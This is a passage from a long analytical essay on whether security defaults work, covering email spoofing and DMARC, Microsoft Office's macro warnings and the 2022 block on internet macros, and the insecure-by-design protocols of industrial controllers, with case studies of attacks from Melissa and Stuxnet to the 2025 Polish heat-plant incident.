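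The FBI's figure doesn't separate out the losses that involved a forged address. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) describes spoofing as one of the most common techniques in business email compromise but gives no percentage. Other cases involve lookalike domains, misleading display names or hacked mailboxes, and DMARC stops none of these. Spoofing therefore cost these victims at most $3 billion, and possibly far less.

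Reported losses have barely changed since the new rules took effect. The FBI reported $2.9 billion for 2023, the last full year before Google and Yahoo began to apply them. The rules may still have helped, since losses might otherwise have risen. They also target bulk mail to personal accounts, while someone who forges an invoice sends a few messages to a business. But the figures are consistent with criminals switching to a similar-looking domain when they can no longer forge the real one.

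Data on mail traffic support this. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare data, reports that 89% of messages passed DMARC in the third quarter of 2026, meaning that they came from the domain they claimed to come from. But malicious messages made up 10.7% of mail that quarter, up from 5.4% a year earlier.

When Pat pays the false invoice, Mercer loses the money and may have to dispute with Harlow whether the real invoice is still due. Neither company's mail provider loses anything. Email has no equivalent of the card networks' rule that charges counterfeit fraud to whoever failed to adopt chips, so a company that neglects its DMARC policy doesn't pay for the forgeries this allows. Mercer's best protection is for Pat to telephone Harlow on a number already in the files before changing any bank details. This stops the fraud whether the attacker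 forged the domain, imitated it or stole the password to it.

### The price of refusing mail

No important user gave up email because sender addresses could be forged. Email was valuable because it could reach everyone, including strangers. Klensin warned in 2008 that sites would threaten this reach if they used their right to refuse mail too freely.

Some of that damage has happened. Hager and Petrlic (2026) found that large providers reject some mail that is correctly authenticated and follows every policy. They traced these rejections to failures in the DNS, which receivers must consult to check a message, so senders lose legitimate messages even when they have set everything up correctly.

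Mailing list operators had to solve a problem they had not caused. Around ten years ago, large consumer mail services began to publish DMARC "reject" policies for their own domains. Any message that one of their users sent to a list could then bounce from other subscribers' servers, and after enough bounces the list's software would remove those subscribers. Most operators now replace the author's address in the "From" line with one at the list's own domain, which satisfies DMARC but hides who wrote the message. Engineers spent a decade on better methods, but Herr and Levine report that none has been widely adopted.

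The new DMARC standard forbids receivers to refuse a message solely because the sender's domain has a "reject" policy. It also advises domains whose users post to mailing lists not to publish such a policy. Herr and Levine, who edited the standard, acknowledge in it that few organizations follow this advice and that nothing they write is likely to change that. The IETF can't enforce its standards by refusing mail, but Google, Yahoo and Microsoft can. When those companies began refusing mail, senders changed their systems within months.

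## Do warnings or defaults work? Macros in office documents

Microsoft could change how Office handled macros by updating its own software, whereas Google and Yahoo had to get millions of other organizations to change their email settings. Yet for about 25 years, Microsoft asked users whether to run each document's macros. In 2022 it finally changed the default, the setting that applies when the user or administrator does nothing, to block macros in files from the internet.

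### Why a harmful macro looks like a useful one

An accounts clerk might open a spreadsheet of unpaid invoices with a macro that opens a reminder letter in Word, fills in each customer's name and emails the letters. A thief's macro might open a Word document, copy the text and email it to a stranger. Both macros use the same commands and differ only in which document they open and who receives the email. Office can't determine from those differences which macro the user would want.

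In *Microsoft Office 97 Executable Content Security Risks and Countermeasures*, a study of these programs for the US National Security Agency, Breon and Katano (1999) found that a macro had all the powers of the person using Word, including the power to read or change that person's files. Word could also start a macro automatically when someone opened the document, and most macro viruses relied on this. The flaw was unfixable in principle because, to prevent such attacks in Excel, Microsoft would have had to stop running code inside documents, which would "significantly reduce customization capability".

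Microsoft had tried giving its email program, Outlook, a weaker programming language, without commands for reading files or calling the operating system. This achieved little, because a program in that language could still control other parts of Office that could do both.

Antivirus software could recognize known macro viruses, but Breon and Katano expected it to do worse against them than against ordinary viruses. Documents stored macros as readable code, so anyone who received a virus could edit it into a new one. Cohen had already proved that a perfect detector was impossible. Breon and Katano also considered giving up Word but decided this was "not a viable option". People often could get the information they needed only as a Word document, and other word processors weren't necessarily safer.

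### Asking the user

Until the mid-1990s, people generally believed that only programs could carry viruses. In 1994 the researcher Joel McNamara wrote a virus that spread through documents, but he kept it secret. The next year somebody released Concept, which copied itself from one Word document to another and did no other damage. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) recounts that by late 1997 Concept reportedly accounted for half of all virus infections. Microsoft accidentally distributed it on its own CDs. Word ran the macro as soon as someone opened the document, so Concept could spread without anyone deciding to run it.

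Microsoft responded by letting users decide whether to run macros. Word 7.0a was the first Microsoft program with a built-in macro warning, according to Virus Bulletin (1999), and Office 97 also had one. Dormann (2016), in *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?*, compares the warnings in successive versions and considers Office 97's fairly clear. The warning stated that macros could harm the computer. Users could then open the document with macros, open it without them, not open it, or read more about the risk.

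Most users had no good way to decide whether to enable macros. The Boston Globe (1997) pointed out that Word 97 couldn't distinguish "a harmless toolbar from a vicious virus", so it showed the same warning for both. Breon and Katano add that the warning appeared even for documents whose macros someone had already deleted. If users disabled the macros to be safe, Word wouldn't let them edit the document.

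Microsoft's *WD*, a page of frequently asked questions about macro viruses, includes a question from a user who never shared files and was tired of the warning prompts. Microsoft explained how to turn them off but recommended against doing so.

### Melissa

On Friday 26 March 1999, people began receiving emails from acquaintances with a Word document attached and the message "Here is that document you asked for". If a recipient opened the document and allowed its macros to run, a virus called Melissa sent the same email to the first 50 entries in their address book. It also lowered Word's security setting so that Word would no longer warn them about macros. CERT/CC, the American centre that later issued the first Spectre notice, reported in an advisory (1999) that Melissa used no new vulnerability. In a later FAQ (1999), CERT/CC reported that the virus had reached more than 100,000 computers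 by Monday and that some organizations had to take their mail systems offline.

Attackers soon told users to ignore the warning. Papa, a related Excel virus, arrived in an email that read "Urgent info inside. Disregard macro warning." The subject line claimed that the workbook came from the virus researcher Fred Cohen. Microsoft (1999) responded to both outbreaks by noting that the warning was on by default and advising users to disable any macro they weren't sure about.

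Breon and Katano wrote that every Melissa victim had either enabled the macros or previously turned off the warning. This claim may be slightly too strong, because Melissa also infected Word's standard template, and CERT/CC warned that unpatched copies of Word 97 might run macros from a template without asking. Even if the claim is accurate, it counts against the warning as much as against the victims, since the email came from someone they knew.

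### Signatures and security levels

Office 2000 let people decide in advance whether macros would run. CERT/CC describes three security levels in Word 2000. At "High", Word silently ignored macros unless they were digitally signed by a source the user had chosen to trust. At "Medium", it asked each time, as Word 97 did, and at "Low", it ran everything. The decision to run a macro now belonged partly to whoever set the level and partly to the companies that signed macros.

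A signature shows who sent a macro but not whether the macro is safe. Breon and Katano noted that a trusted sender's computer might have a virus, and that a macro running with the sender's privileges could send email under the sender's signature. Dormann warns that attackers may also obtain a trusted company's signing key. Once a macro had run, it could also lower the security setting for all other macros, as the Melissa virus had done.

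The warning became safer but less informative. According to Dormann, from Office 2000 to Office 2003 the box offered only "OK" and "Help", and "OK" opened the document with its macros disabled, which protected users who clicked it without reading.

Macro viruses became much rarer in the years after Melissa, and sources disagree about why. Check Point Research thinks criminals lost interest because they had begun to attack for profit and thought macros couldn't record passwords or intercept web traffic. eWeek's *Document Macro Malware on the Rebound* (2014) credits new features in the 2007 version of Word. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft's researchers credited a default setting that disabled macros and notified the user. If Microsoft was right, warnings did some good when the user had to take an extra step to run the macro.

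### One yellow button

Office 2007 replaced the box with a bar across the top of the document. A user who clicked "Options" saw an explanation of the risk next to the choice to enable the macros. In Office 2010, Microsoft simplified the bar, leaving one button, "Enable Content". Dormann calls the change a step backwards, because the only obvious choice was the dangerous one. Clicking the words "Macros have been disabled" did open an explanation, but Dormann, a professional security analyst, discovered this only when he had almost finished writing his article.

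Office 2010 also introduced Protected View, which opened files from the internet in a restricted, read-only mode. Users now had to click once to leave Protected View and again to run the macros.

Criminals returned to macros when they realized that a macro only a few lines long could download a more powerful program to do the stealing. They still needed the user's clicks, so they put instructions in the document. Netskope's *Office documents and cloud apps perfect for malware delivery* describes an attack in which a spreadsheet told readers to open it on their own computer and click "Enable Content" to see its contents. Another attack used a PowerPoint file that looked blank if the user disabled the macros, which might encourage the user to try again and enable them.

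The security company Sophos found 75 new kinds of Word macro malware in the first half of 2014, eWeek reported. By spring 2015, Microsoft was reporting half a million infected computers, according to The Register's *Macroviruses are BACK and are the future of malware, says Microsoft* (2015). Check Point Research joked that criminals had found a vulnerability no one could patch, the user's willingness to click. It named this vulnerability "CVE-0", after the standard catalogue of software flaws.

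Check Point Research also tried to detect the documents by using software to read the instructions in them. Attackers responded by distorting the text so that people could still read it but software couldn't, as websites do to keep out automated visitors.

### An option for administrators

In March 2016, Microsoft added a setting to Office 2016 that let administrators, rather than users, decide whether to block macros in files from the internet. With the setting on, a user who followed a malicious document's instructions and left Protected View saw a notice that the administrator had blocked the macros, and had no button to enable them. By then 98% of the threats to Office that Microsoft detected among its business customers used macros.

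Few employees needed macros from strangers. Dormann gives the example of an organization with 10,000 staff, where ten people in the finance department use macros in Excel. An administrator could allow signed macros in Excel for those ten and disable macros everywhere else.

But the block was off by default, and an administrator had to turn it on. Check Point Research imagines a 17-year-old called Jessica, who has free antivirus software and no IT department. Nobody would turn the block on for her, so only Microsoft could protect her.

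Four years later, macros were still a very effective way to attack people. In the spring of 2020, the operators of Emotet, a program that criminals used to install other malware, sent a huge number of infected Office files. The share of Office files among the malware downloads that Netskope detected rose from about 20% to nearly 50%. Many of the targets must have worked for organizations that could have used the 2016 setting, but no one seems to have counted how many of those organizations had turned it on.

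### The default changes, twice

On 7 February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would by default block macros in files from the internet. Users would see a red bar with a "Learn More" button and no button to run the macros. To run them, users would have to save the file, open its properties in Windows and tick the "Unblock" box.

The block depends on the Mark of the Web, a hidden label that Windows normally attaches to downloaded files and saved email attachments to record that they came from the internet. Wixey explains in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* that Microsoft first used such labels for saved web pages, which might otherwise have had too much access to the user's files. Office now reads the label when someone opens a document with macros.

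Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes when Office runs macros in a file from the internet. Office runs them if the file is in a folder that the user or company has marked as trusted, or if a trusted publisher has signed them. Otherwise it follows the administrator's policy. If there is no policy, it blocks the macros unless the user had already enabled them in that same file before the default changed.

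None of these steps examines what the macro does, so Office blocks harmless macros along with harmful ones and doesn't need to tell them apart. Some harmful files escape the rule. Windows can't label files on disks that use the older FAT32 format, files that OneDrive automatically copies to the computer have no label, and the change covers only Office for Windows. It also doesn't protect people with old copies of Office, whom criminals were still successfully attacking in 2022, according to TechRadar's *That boring-looking Excel spreadsheet could be used to spread malware*.

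The dates matter for judging how well the new default worked.

| Date | Change to macros in files from the internet |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2022 | Microsoft announces the block |
| 12 April 2022 | Users of the preview version start to receive it |
| 7 July 2022 | Microsoft withdraws it |
| 27 July 2022 | Microsoft starts sending it to users of the main version |
| 11 October 2022 | Companies that update monthly receive it |
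| 10 January 2023 | Companies on the slowest update schedule receive it |

Microsoft gave little explanation for the withdrawal. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* quotes an employee who wrote, "Based on feedback, we’re rolling back this change." Microsoft restarted the rollout less than three weeks later, with clearer instructions for people who needed macros, including those who kept files on SharePoint or a shared network drive. One reader of a Sophos article complained that the block punished "the good guys". He said that to help a less experienced colleague, he would now have to send the macro as plain text with a page of instructions.

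### Did the block cause the fall?

The most quoted figures come from Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*. Proofpoint, which sells email security, counted about 66% fewer campaigns with macro attachments in June 2022 than in October 2021. A campaign is a group of related malicious emails, from a handful to many thousands. Computer Weekly reported that campaigns using the usual kind of macro fell from just under 70 to just over 21. With numbers this small, a few criminal groups can change the result considerably. For example, Proofpoint attributes a jump in older Excel macros in March 2022 to the group behind Emotet.

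Netskope, which sells network security, saw a similar fall. Canzanese (2022) reports that Office files made up 35% of the malware the company detected in mid-2021 and less than 15% from February 2022 onwards. This share would also fall if other kinds of malware increased.

Almost all of this fall happened before most users had the block. Proofpoint's period ends in June 2022, a month before the main rollout, and Netskope's figure had already fallen below 15% in the month of the announcement. Microsoft had also announced a separate restriction on the older Excel macros in 2021. That restriction took effect around the start of 2022 and may explain some of the fall.

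Police action may also explain some of the fall. International police took down Emotet's network in January 2021, and malicious Office files fell by 64%, according to the security company SonicWall. The criminals were back within ten months. Netskope's figure for 2021 was unusually high because other groups were imitating Emotet's success, so part of the later fall may have been a return to normal.

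Still, there is good reason to think the announcement itself had an effect. At least ten of the criminal groups that Proofpoint tracks began using Windows shortcut files after February 2022, and more than half of the 15 that used disk images had started after January. They appear to have been preparing for a change they knew was coming. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no products to sell, drew the same conclusion that June in *Changing Criminal Tactics in Response to Microsoft’s Blocking of Internet Macros* (2022).

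When Microsoft withdrew the block in July, Canzanese expected attackers to "pick up right where they left off". But Wixey's figures for Sophos show that detections of the common Word and Excel formats fell overall between April and September 2022. The three-week withdrawal was probably too short for criminals to rebuild their old methods, particularly as Microsoft had said the block would return.

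### Where the attackers went

Attackers first tried to keep the label off their documents. They put the document inside another file, such as a compressed archive or a disk image (a single file that Windows can open like a disc). Windows labelled the outer file, but the document inside often had no label, so Office treated the macro as it had before 2022 and offered the user the old button. Attackers could also replace the document with a shortcut that started the malware directly.

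In Proofpoint's data, the number of campaigns using containers or shortcuts rose by nearly 175% between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns with shortcuts alone rose by 1,675%, so there must have been very few at the start. Wixey found a less consistent pattern at Sophos. Disk images increased until July, rare archive formats rose until mid-June and then fluctuated, and common archives such as ZIP hardly changed until they spiked in September.

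Some makers of archive software closed the gap by having their programs copy the label from an archive to the files extracted from it. The popular program 7-Zip added this option in 2022 but left it off by default, so users had to find the setting.

A later overview by Proofpoint describes criminals trying one method after another, with others copying whatever seemed to work. It found no single replacement for macros that they had all adopted. This suggests that the substitutes were less reliable than macros, since criminals would presumably have settled on one that worked equally well.

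By 2025 many attackers had stopped sending files. Proofpoint found links four times as often as attachments in malicious emails. One method, ClickFix, uses a web page that shows a fake error or a fake check that the visitor is human. SC Media explains that the page tells the visitor to fix the problem by pasting a command into the part of the computer that runs commands. Proofpoint reported that ClickFix campaigns increased by nearly 400% in the year to May 2025. According to the training organization SANS, one prominent criminal group changed its methods several times that year, at one point adopting ClickFix.

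Criminals often don't need to run anything on the victim's computer, because they can ask for the password on a fake login page. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that stealing login details was still the main purpose of malicious attachments and links. In a more elaborate campaign that quarter, attackers hid malware behind calendar invitations, emails nested inside other emails, and a redirect through Microsoft's own login system.

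Malicious attachments haven't disappeared either. Web pages sent as attachments were still uncommon in Proofpoint's 2022 figures, but they made up more than three-quarters of the malicious files in a report by the security company Barracuda, according to BetaNews' *Almost a quarter of HTML email attachments are malicious*. Help Net Security's *Email blind spots are back to bite security teams* summarizes a 2026 report by Hornetsecurity, another seller of email protection, in which the use of old-format Word files to carry malware grew by more than 118% in a year. Attackers may be returning to these files because many security teams no longer consider them dangerous.

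### Did fewer people get infected?

Nobody has published a count of total infections before and after the change. The Hornetsecurity report found that malware in email rose by more than 130% in a year, but this measures what criminals sent, not how many computers they infected, and it comes more than three years after the change. Totals also rise and fall for other reasons. According to Microsoft, phishing attacks linked to one criminal service, Tycoon2FA, fell by 54% between December 2025 and January 2026 and then rose by 44% in February.

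Check Point Research rejected the cynical view that mitigations are useless because a motivated attacker always finds a way round them. It cited Dton, a Nigerian spammer it had investigated, who used simple macro malware and resented every extra expense. If criminals like Dton have to pay for a way round the block, some may give up. Wixey adds that the new attacks often need more steps, which gives defenders more chances to stop them.

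Both arguments make it plausible that the block prevented some infections, particularly while criminals were still experimenting, but they don't show a lasting fall in infections. Attackers who moved to ClickFix found people willing to follow a stranger's instructions through several steps, so making an action inconvenient will not always protect the user. The macro block has the same weakness, since an attacker can try to talk someone into ticking "Unblock". A company can reduce that risk by disabling macros completely for staff who don't need them.

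The new default still worked better than years of warnings had. A warning leaves the decision to a person who usually can't judge the macro, just when an attacker is giving them a reason to run it. Under the 2022 default, the macro stayed blocked if the person did nothing or clicked the most obvious button. Criminals had been getting past warnings since Melissa, but they began abandoning macros before most computers had the block.

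Microsoft could have made this change earlier, since it had built a block based on the same label by 2016. It left that block off by default for six years, including during Emotet's 2020 campaign. The complaints of July 2022 help explain its caution, but they delayed the main rollout by less than three weeks. Unlike Flash, macros survived the change, because companies could still use them from trusted folders and publishers. A harmful macro that gets into one of those folders can still do everything it could before.

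## Does isolation last? Industrial control systems

Microsoft could protect most Office users by changing one default setting, but nobody can do that for industrial controllers, many of which execute any command they receive. Their owners mostly left the controllers unchanged and tried to keep outsiders off the networks connected to them. How well this worked depended on how long those networks stayed closed.

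### What a controller does

A small town's water tower might have a sensor that measures the water level and a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that reads the sensor many times a second. The controller starts a pump when the level falls below three metres and stops it when the level reaches five. An engineer writes these rules on a laptop and loads them into the controller. In the town office, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from the tower and other sites, shows them on a screen, and lets an operator start or stop the pump by hand. Power stations, refineries and factories use the same arrangement on a larger scale.

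The SCADA system and the controller exchange messages in an agreed format, called a protocol. A simple one, Modbus, dates from 1979 and is still common. A Modbus message to stop the pump contains the controller's number, a code that means "switch an output", the number of the pump's output, and the value "off". The message has no field for a password or signature, so the controller can't distinguish the operator's message from a stranger's. Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* notes that Modbus has no encryption and doesn't require authentication (proof of who is sending).

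Leaving out authentication made sense when the cables ran only within the plant, because anyone who could reach them could have switched off a pump by hand. Requiring a password could also keep an operator who had forgotten it from stopping a machine in an emergency. But the equipment lasted much longer than the closed networks it was designed for. Dale Peterson, who founded the control-system security company Digital Bond, said on a podcast from R Street, a Washington think tank, that for a long time owners installed systems that were "then not touched for decades".

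### "Insecure by design"

Peterson (2011) calls this weakness "insecure by design", in a paper of the same name. Anyone who can reach a typical controller, he wrote, can send it commands, as an operator does; replace its program, so that the pump keeps running when the tower is full; and replace its firmware, the built-in software that everything else on the controller depends on. This was true of "even the latest and most expensive models".

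Two years later Peterson (2013), in *Insecure By Design Secure By Design*, gave a stricter definition. A controller is insecure by design if an attacker can achieve their goals with features that the manufacturer deliberately added and described in the manual. Careless programming is a separate problem. (He credited the phrase to a Digital Bond project of 2012, though he had used it in 2011 and couldn't remember then who had coined it.)

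His argument about patches follows from this definition. Suppose a researcher discovers that a malformed message crashes a controller, and the manufacturer fixes the bug. An attacker who could have sent the malformed message can still send the documented "stop" command, which has the same effect and is easier to find. In *How Should ICS-CERT Handle Insecure By Design*, Peterson (2011) compares such patches to caulking the windows of a building that has no roof. He still wanted manufacturers to fix bugs, partly because ordinary network traffic sometimes crashed controllers. But he thought most single bugs made little difference to an attacker, and quoted another specialist, Ralph Langner, as saying that professionals "don't bother with vulnerabilities; they use features".

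If Peterson is right, the usual measures of security are misleading. *Internet-Exposed ICS Devices Raise Alarm for Critical Sectors* (Paganini, 2026) reports that published vulnerabilities in industrial control systems nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. That count mostly reflects how hard people are looking for bugs. Langner complains in *What does insecure by design actually mean for OT/ICS security* (2019) that the worst flaws never get an official alert, because officials reason that everyone has known about them for years and nobody will fix them.

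Unlike perfect virus detection, a fix for this flaw is possible in principle. Engineers know how to authenticate a message, and secure versions of Modbus and several other protocols exist. The obstacle is the equipment already installed. *A Rising Tide* (Bolshev, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that when a protocol changes, all the software that uses it has to change at the same time. If a controller still accepts the old version so that older equipment can communicate with it, an attacker will use the old version.

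Email had the same difficulty, but a water company owns both the controller and the computer that sends the commands, so unlike an email provider, it can replace them without waiting for the rest of the world. But replacement is expensive, and the company would see no benefit unless somebody attacked.

### Zones, firewalls and rules

Most owners kept their equipment and isolated it, much as the US military had isolated its classified computers. The strictest method is an air gap, where the control network has no connection to any other network. Many companies wanted some connection, so they divided their networks into layers. A widely used scheme from Purdue University in the 1990s puts sensors and motors at the bottom, followed by controllers, operators' screens, systems that manage the whole site, and business computers at the top. Firewalls between the layers let through only approved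 traffic. An accountant who needs to know how much water the town pumped can read a copy of the figure in a buffer zone without connecting to the controller.

Regulators made this approach mandatory for the US power grid. In 2008 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved security standards that required utilities to identify their critical computers, draw an "electronic security perimeter" around them, and control every connection that crossed it. The early standards left out most equipment that communicated only over older serial lines, on the theory that outsiders couldn't reach it. In 2023 the commission ordered a new standard for monitoring traffic inside the perimeter, which suggests that it no longer expected the perimeter to keep every attacker out.

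These rules cover the high-voltage grid, but not local power lines or water systems. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to make states check the cybersecurity of their water systems, but it withdrew the requirement that October after several states and water associations sued.

Standards bodies also wrote IEC 62443, a family of standards that covers both dividing a plant into zones and securing individual products. Certification schemes were then based on it, so a buyer could look for a label instead of examining a controller's protocol.

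Isolation had advantages over replacement. An owner could set up a firewall in days without stopping the plant, and it protected every device behind it from outsiders, whatever the device's flaws. But it did nothing to stop an attacker who got past it. Peterson wrote in 2022 that inside the perimeter, access equals compromise, and an attacker is limited only by their knowledge of engineering. He complained that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its predecessors had spent two decades advising owners to keep attackers out and almost never advised them to replace the equipment. He had found one recent exception, in a list of goals where the agency told owners to prioritize replacing old equipment that couldn't use encryption.

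### How the networks opened

People connected control networks to other networks because it was useful. A technician could fix a fault remotely at night instead of driving two hours to the site. A manufacturer could watch a turbine for signs of wear, and managers could see production figures as they changed. IBM's *Do you show up on Shodan?* lists remote access, cellular links, vendors' support platforms and cloud services among the connections that have made once-isolated equipment visible from the internet.

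Cellular modems have been especially hard to keep track of. A pump house in a field may have no other affordable connection, and a contractor can fit a modem in an afternoon. CISA (2026) warned that even water companies with mature security should check for modems that operators, vendors or contractors had installed without documenting them. An owner who doesn't know about such a modem believes the controller is isolated and has no reason to look for one.

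Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted about 134,000 exposed industrial hosts in early 2026, about 4% more than in 2024. According to Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), more than 40,000 of them are in the United States. About 70% of the total are on consumer and mobile networks, where the address identifies the phone company and not the equipment's owner, so a researcher who discovers an exposed pump controller there often can't find anyone to warn.

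Other counts differ widely. Bitsight's *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting* gives the higher figure in its title. Flare's *427 or 4 Devices?* shows how much the count depends on the method. Modbus devices don't have to identify themselves when asked, so a search of Britain for anything that answers in Modbus found about a hundred times as many devices as a search for those that give their name. Many exposed devices control the heating or lighting of a building, where an attack would do limited harm. The trend is clearer than the total. Kopriva (2024), in *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, had seen signs of a decline in 2021, when there were about 75,000 to 80,000 devices, but found about 30,000 more three years later. Bitsight also saw a decline that reversed.

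### Two tests, ten years apart

In January 2012 Digital Bond tried to force manufacturers to act through Project Basecamp, in which researchers examined a handful of controllers and published working attacks on them, some as modules for Metasploit, a free security-testing tool. SecurityWeek's *From Basecamp to Icefall* explains that they hoped for a "Firesheep moment". Firesheep, a browser add-on released in 2010, let anyone on a café's Wi-Fi take over other customers' Facebook accounts. Specialists had known about the weakness for years, but large websites began encrypting all their traffic only after Firesheep made the weakness embarrassing.

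Ten years later the security company Forescout checked whether the shaming had worked. Its OT:ICEFALL project reported 56 flaws in products from ten manufacturers, and its researchers concluded that not much had changed. In a related paper, *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023) examined 45 product families, which they chose because Forescout's customers commonly used them, and found at least one trivial weakness in each.

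None of the systems whose programs were examined required a digital signature on a new program, so a controller had no way to verify that its owner had written it. Only about half the devices required any authentication before accepting new firmware, and some of those used the same password on every unit. Some controllers have a physical switch that prevents changes to the program unless someone at the site turns it, but only 17% of the devices had a switch with separate positions for running and programming.

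About three-quarters of the products had a security certificate. Wetzels and colleagues think the certifiers often checked that a security feature was present without checking that it worked. For example, a tester sees the engineer's software ask for a password and records that the controller has authentication. But only that software checks the password, and the controller accepts commands from anyone who uses different software. Auditors are also unlikely to catch the problem at higher levels of certification, because a product that passes the password requirement at the lowest level, meant to prevent accidents, has also met it for the highest level, meant to stop foreign governments.

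Forescout sells tools for monitoring networks like these, so it benefits from bad news about controllers. Manufacturers disputed some of the findings, and more than ten disagreements remained at publication. Yokogawa, for example, kept unsigned firmware for compatibility with older equipment and did not accept that it was a vulnerability. The two projects are also not strictly comparable, since Basecamp was much smaller and many of ICEFALL's products were designed before it. But manufacturers were still making some of those old designs in 2022, so new plants were buying them.

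Shaming worked on Facebook because Facebook could protect every user at once by enabling encryption on its own servers. A controller manufacturer that adds authentication protects only the customers who buy the new model and turn the feature on. Customers already had isolation, so buying the new model seemed unnecessary.

### What attackers have needed

The table lists the best-known attacks and tools, and what the attackers used in each case.

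| When and where | What the attackers used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Infected USB sticks, unknown Windows flaws, detailed knowledge of a uranium enrichment plant | Centrifuges broke while operators saw normal readings |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Emailed Office documents with macros, stolen remote-access passwords, months of preparation | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
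| Ukraine, December 2016 | Malware that sent commands in the grid's own protocols | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Knowledge of one manufacturer's safety controllers, and a switch left in the "program" position | The attackers' mistake shut down a petrochemical plant and exposed them |
| Pipedream, 2022 | A toolkit for several manufacturers' controllers | Researchers found it before any known use |
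| United States, from November 2023 | Exposed controllers, many with default passwords | At least 75 devices compromised |
| Poland, December 2025 | Weakly protected remote access, default passwords, a week or more inside the networks | Damaged equipment at over 30 wind and solar farms, and a stopped turbine at a heat plant |
| United States, from March 2026 | Exposed controllers and the manufacturers' own programming software | Altered programs, some disruption and financial loss |
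| US water systems, July 2026 | Exposed controllers, mostly on cellular modems | Loss of pressure, flooding and boil-water notices |

Stuxnet's makers needed previously unknown flaws to get through Windows computers to the controllers, but the controllers accepted the new program as they would have accepted an engineer's. Daniel dos Santos of Forescout told SecurityWeek that most later malware for industrial equipment, including Triton and Pipedream, also relied on weak design rather than programming errors. This supports Peterson's view that attackers have little use for the bugs that manufacturers patch.

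More recent attackers generally needed less skill and mostly did less harm. In the 2026 campaign that US agencies attribute to a group linked to Iran, the attackers connected to exposed controllers with the same software that engineers use, without having to break into anything. They did need to understand the programs they altered. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that some of their changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without warning.

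The attacks on water systems that July were cruder. The attackers locked out the owners by changing the controllers' network addresses and setting passwords, after turning on the password feature where necessary, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). CISA later said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water systems that month, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The FBI and EPA also noticed that contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so a method that worked against one customer could work against the same contractor's others.

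### Through a private network to a Polish heat plant

The attack in Poland shows most clearly how isolation fails, because the victims had made some effort to maintain it. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reconstructs how attackers got from a wind farm to a separate company's plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people.

Both sites communicated with the regional grid operator over a private mobile network, which uses ordinary phone masts but has no direct connection to the internet. The attackers began at the wind farm's firewall, which also provided remote access for staff. Its login page was open to the internet and required only a password.

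A cellular router behind the firewall was connected to the private network. The grid operator required control messages to pass between this router and the farm's control unit over a serial cable, and the farm had complied. But the router had a second connection, to the farm's own network, which staff could use to manage it. The operator's rules didn't mention that connection, and the attackers used it to reach the private network.

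The private network let any device on it contact any other, although the farm and the heat plant had no reason to communicate. On 18 December the attackers started searching it and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. The controller was connected to the plant's internal network, which they explored for a week. On the morning of 29 December they switched several other controllers to "stop" and set passwords to prevent staff from restarting them. The steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down.

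Staff restored the controllers to their factory settings and reloaded saved copies of the programs, and no customer lost heat or power. They first assumed a maintenance contractor had made a mistake. CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, suspected an attack only because it knew what had happened at the wind farms that day. It needed more than three months to work out the attack's route.

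CERT Polska found in its surveys that private networks in Poland commonly let devices contact one another, and it believes the same is true in many other countries. It recommends separating the devices and, where a plant doesn't control the network, trusting that network no more than the internet. The FBI and EPA had listed private mobile networks among the "isolated architectures" that water companies should consider nine days before this advice appeared. The two recommendations are compatible, because a private network that keeps its devices apart is much better than direct exposure to the internet. But an owner who read only the American advice could have bought the kind of network that failed in Poland.

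### Was the lack of damage luck?

Serious physical damage has been rare, even though controllers have few defenses of their own. One explanation is that reaching a controller is only the first step of an attack. Bolshev and colleagues explain that an attacker who wants to damage a plant often has to wait until its machinery is in a particular state, then suppress alarms and override safety limits at the right moment, or the operators will notice and step in. In a laboratory, the researchers made a motor shake violently while the operator's screen showed a normal value, but to do this they had to understand in detail how each device measured the signal. Few criminals have such knowledge, and stealing data or locking up office computers is an easier way to make money.

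Physical systems also have reserves and manual controls. In Braham, Minnesota, public works staff noticed a well malfunctioning, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). The town's tower usually holds two days' supply, so nobody lost water. Plymouth, a larger Minnesota city, ran two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations by hand until it had dealt with the attack. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* says officials found no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe.

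Peterson says society has been "lucky" that attackers have not more often exploited a weakness that everyone knew about. Triton strongly supports his view. The attackers had got into the controllers that shut down a petrochemical plant before it can explode or release poisonous gas, and the plant's staff discovered them because the attackers made a mistake. Specialist knowledge is also easier to acquire than it seems. Dos Santos told SecurityWeek that his team needed one day to two weeks to learn to exploit the simplest protocols, and that criminals could buy the equipment second-hand on eBay.

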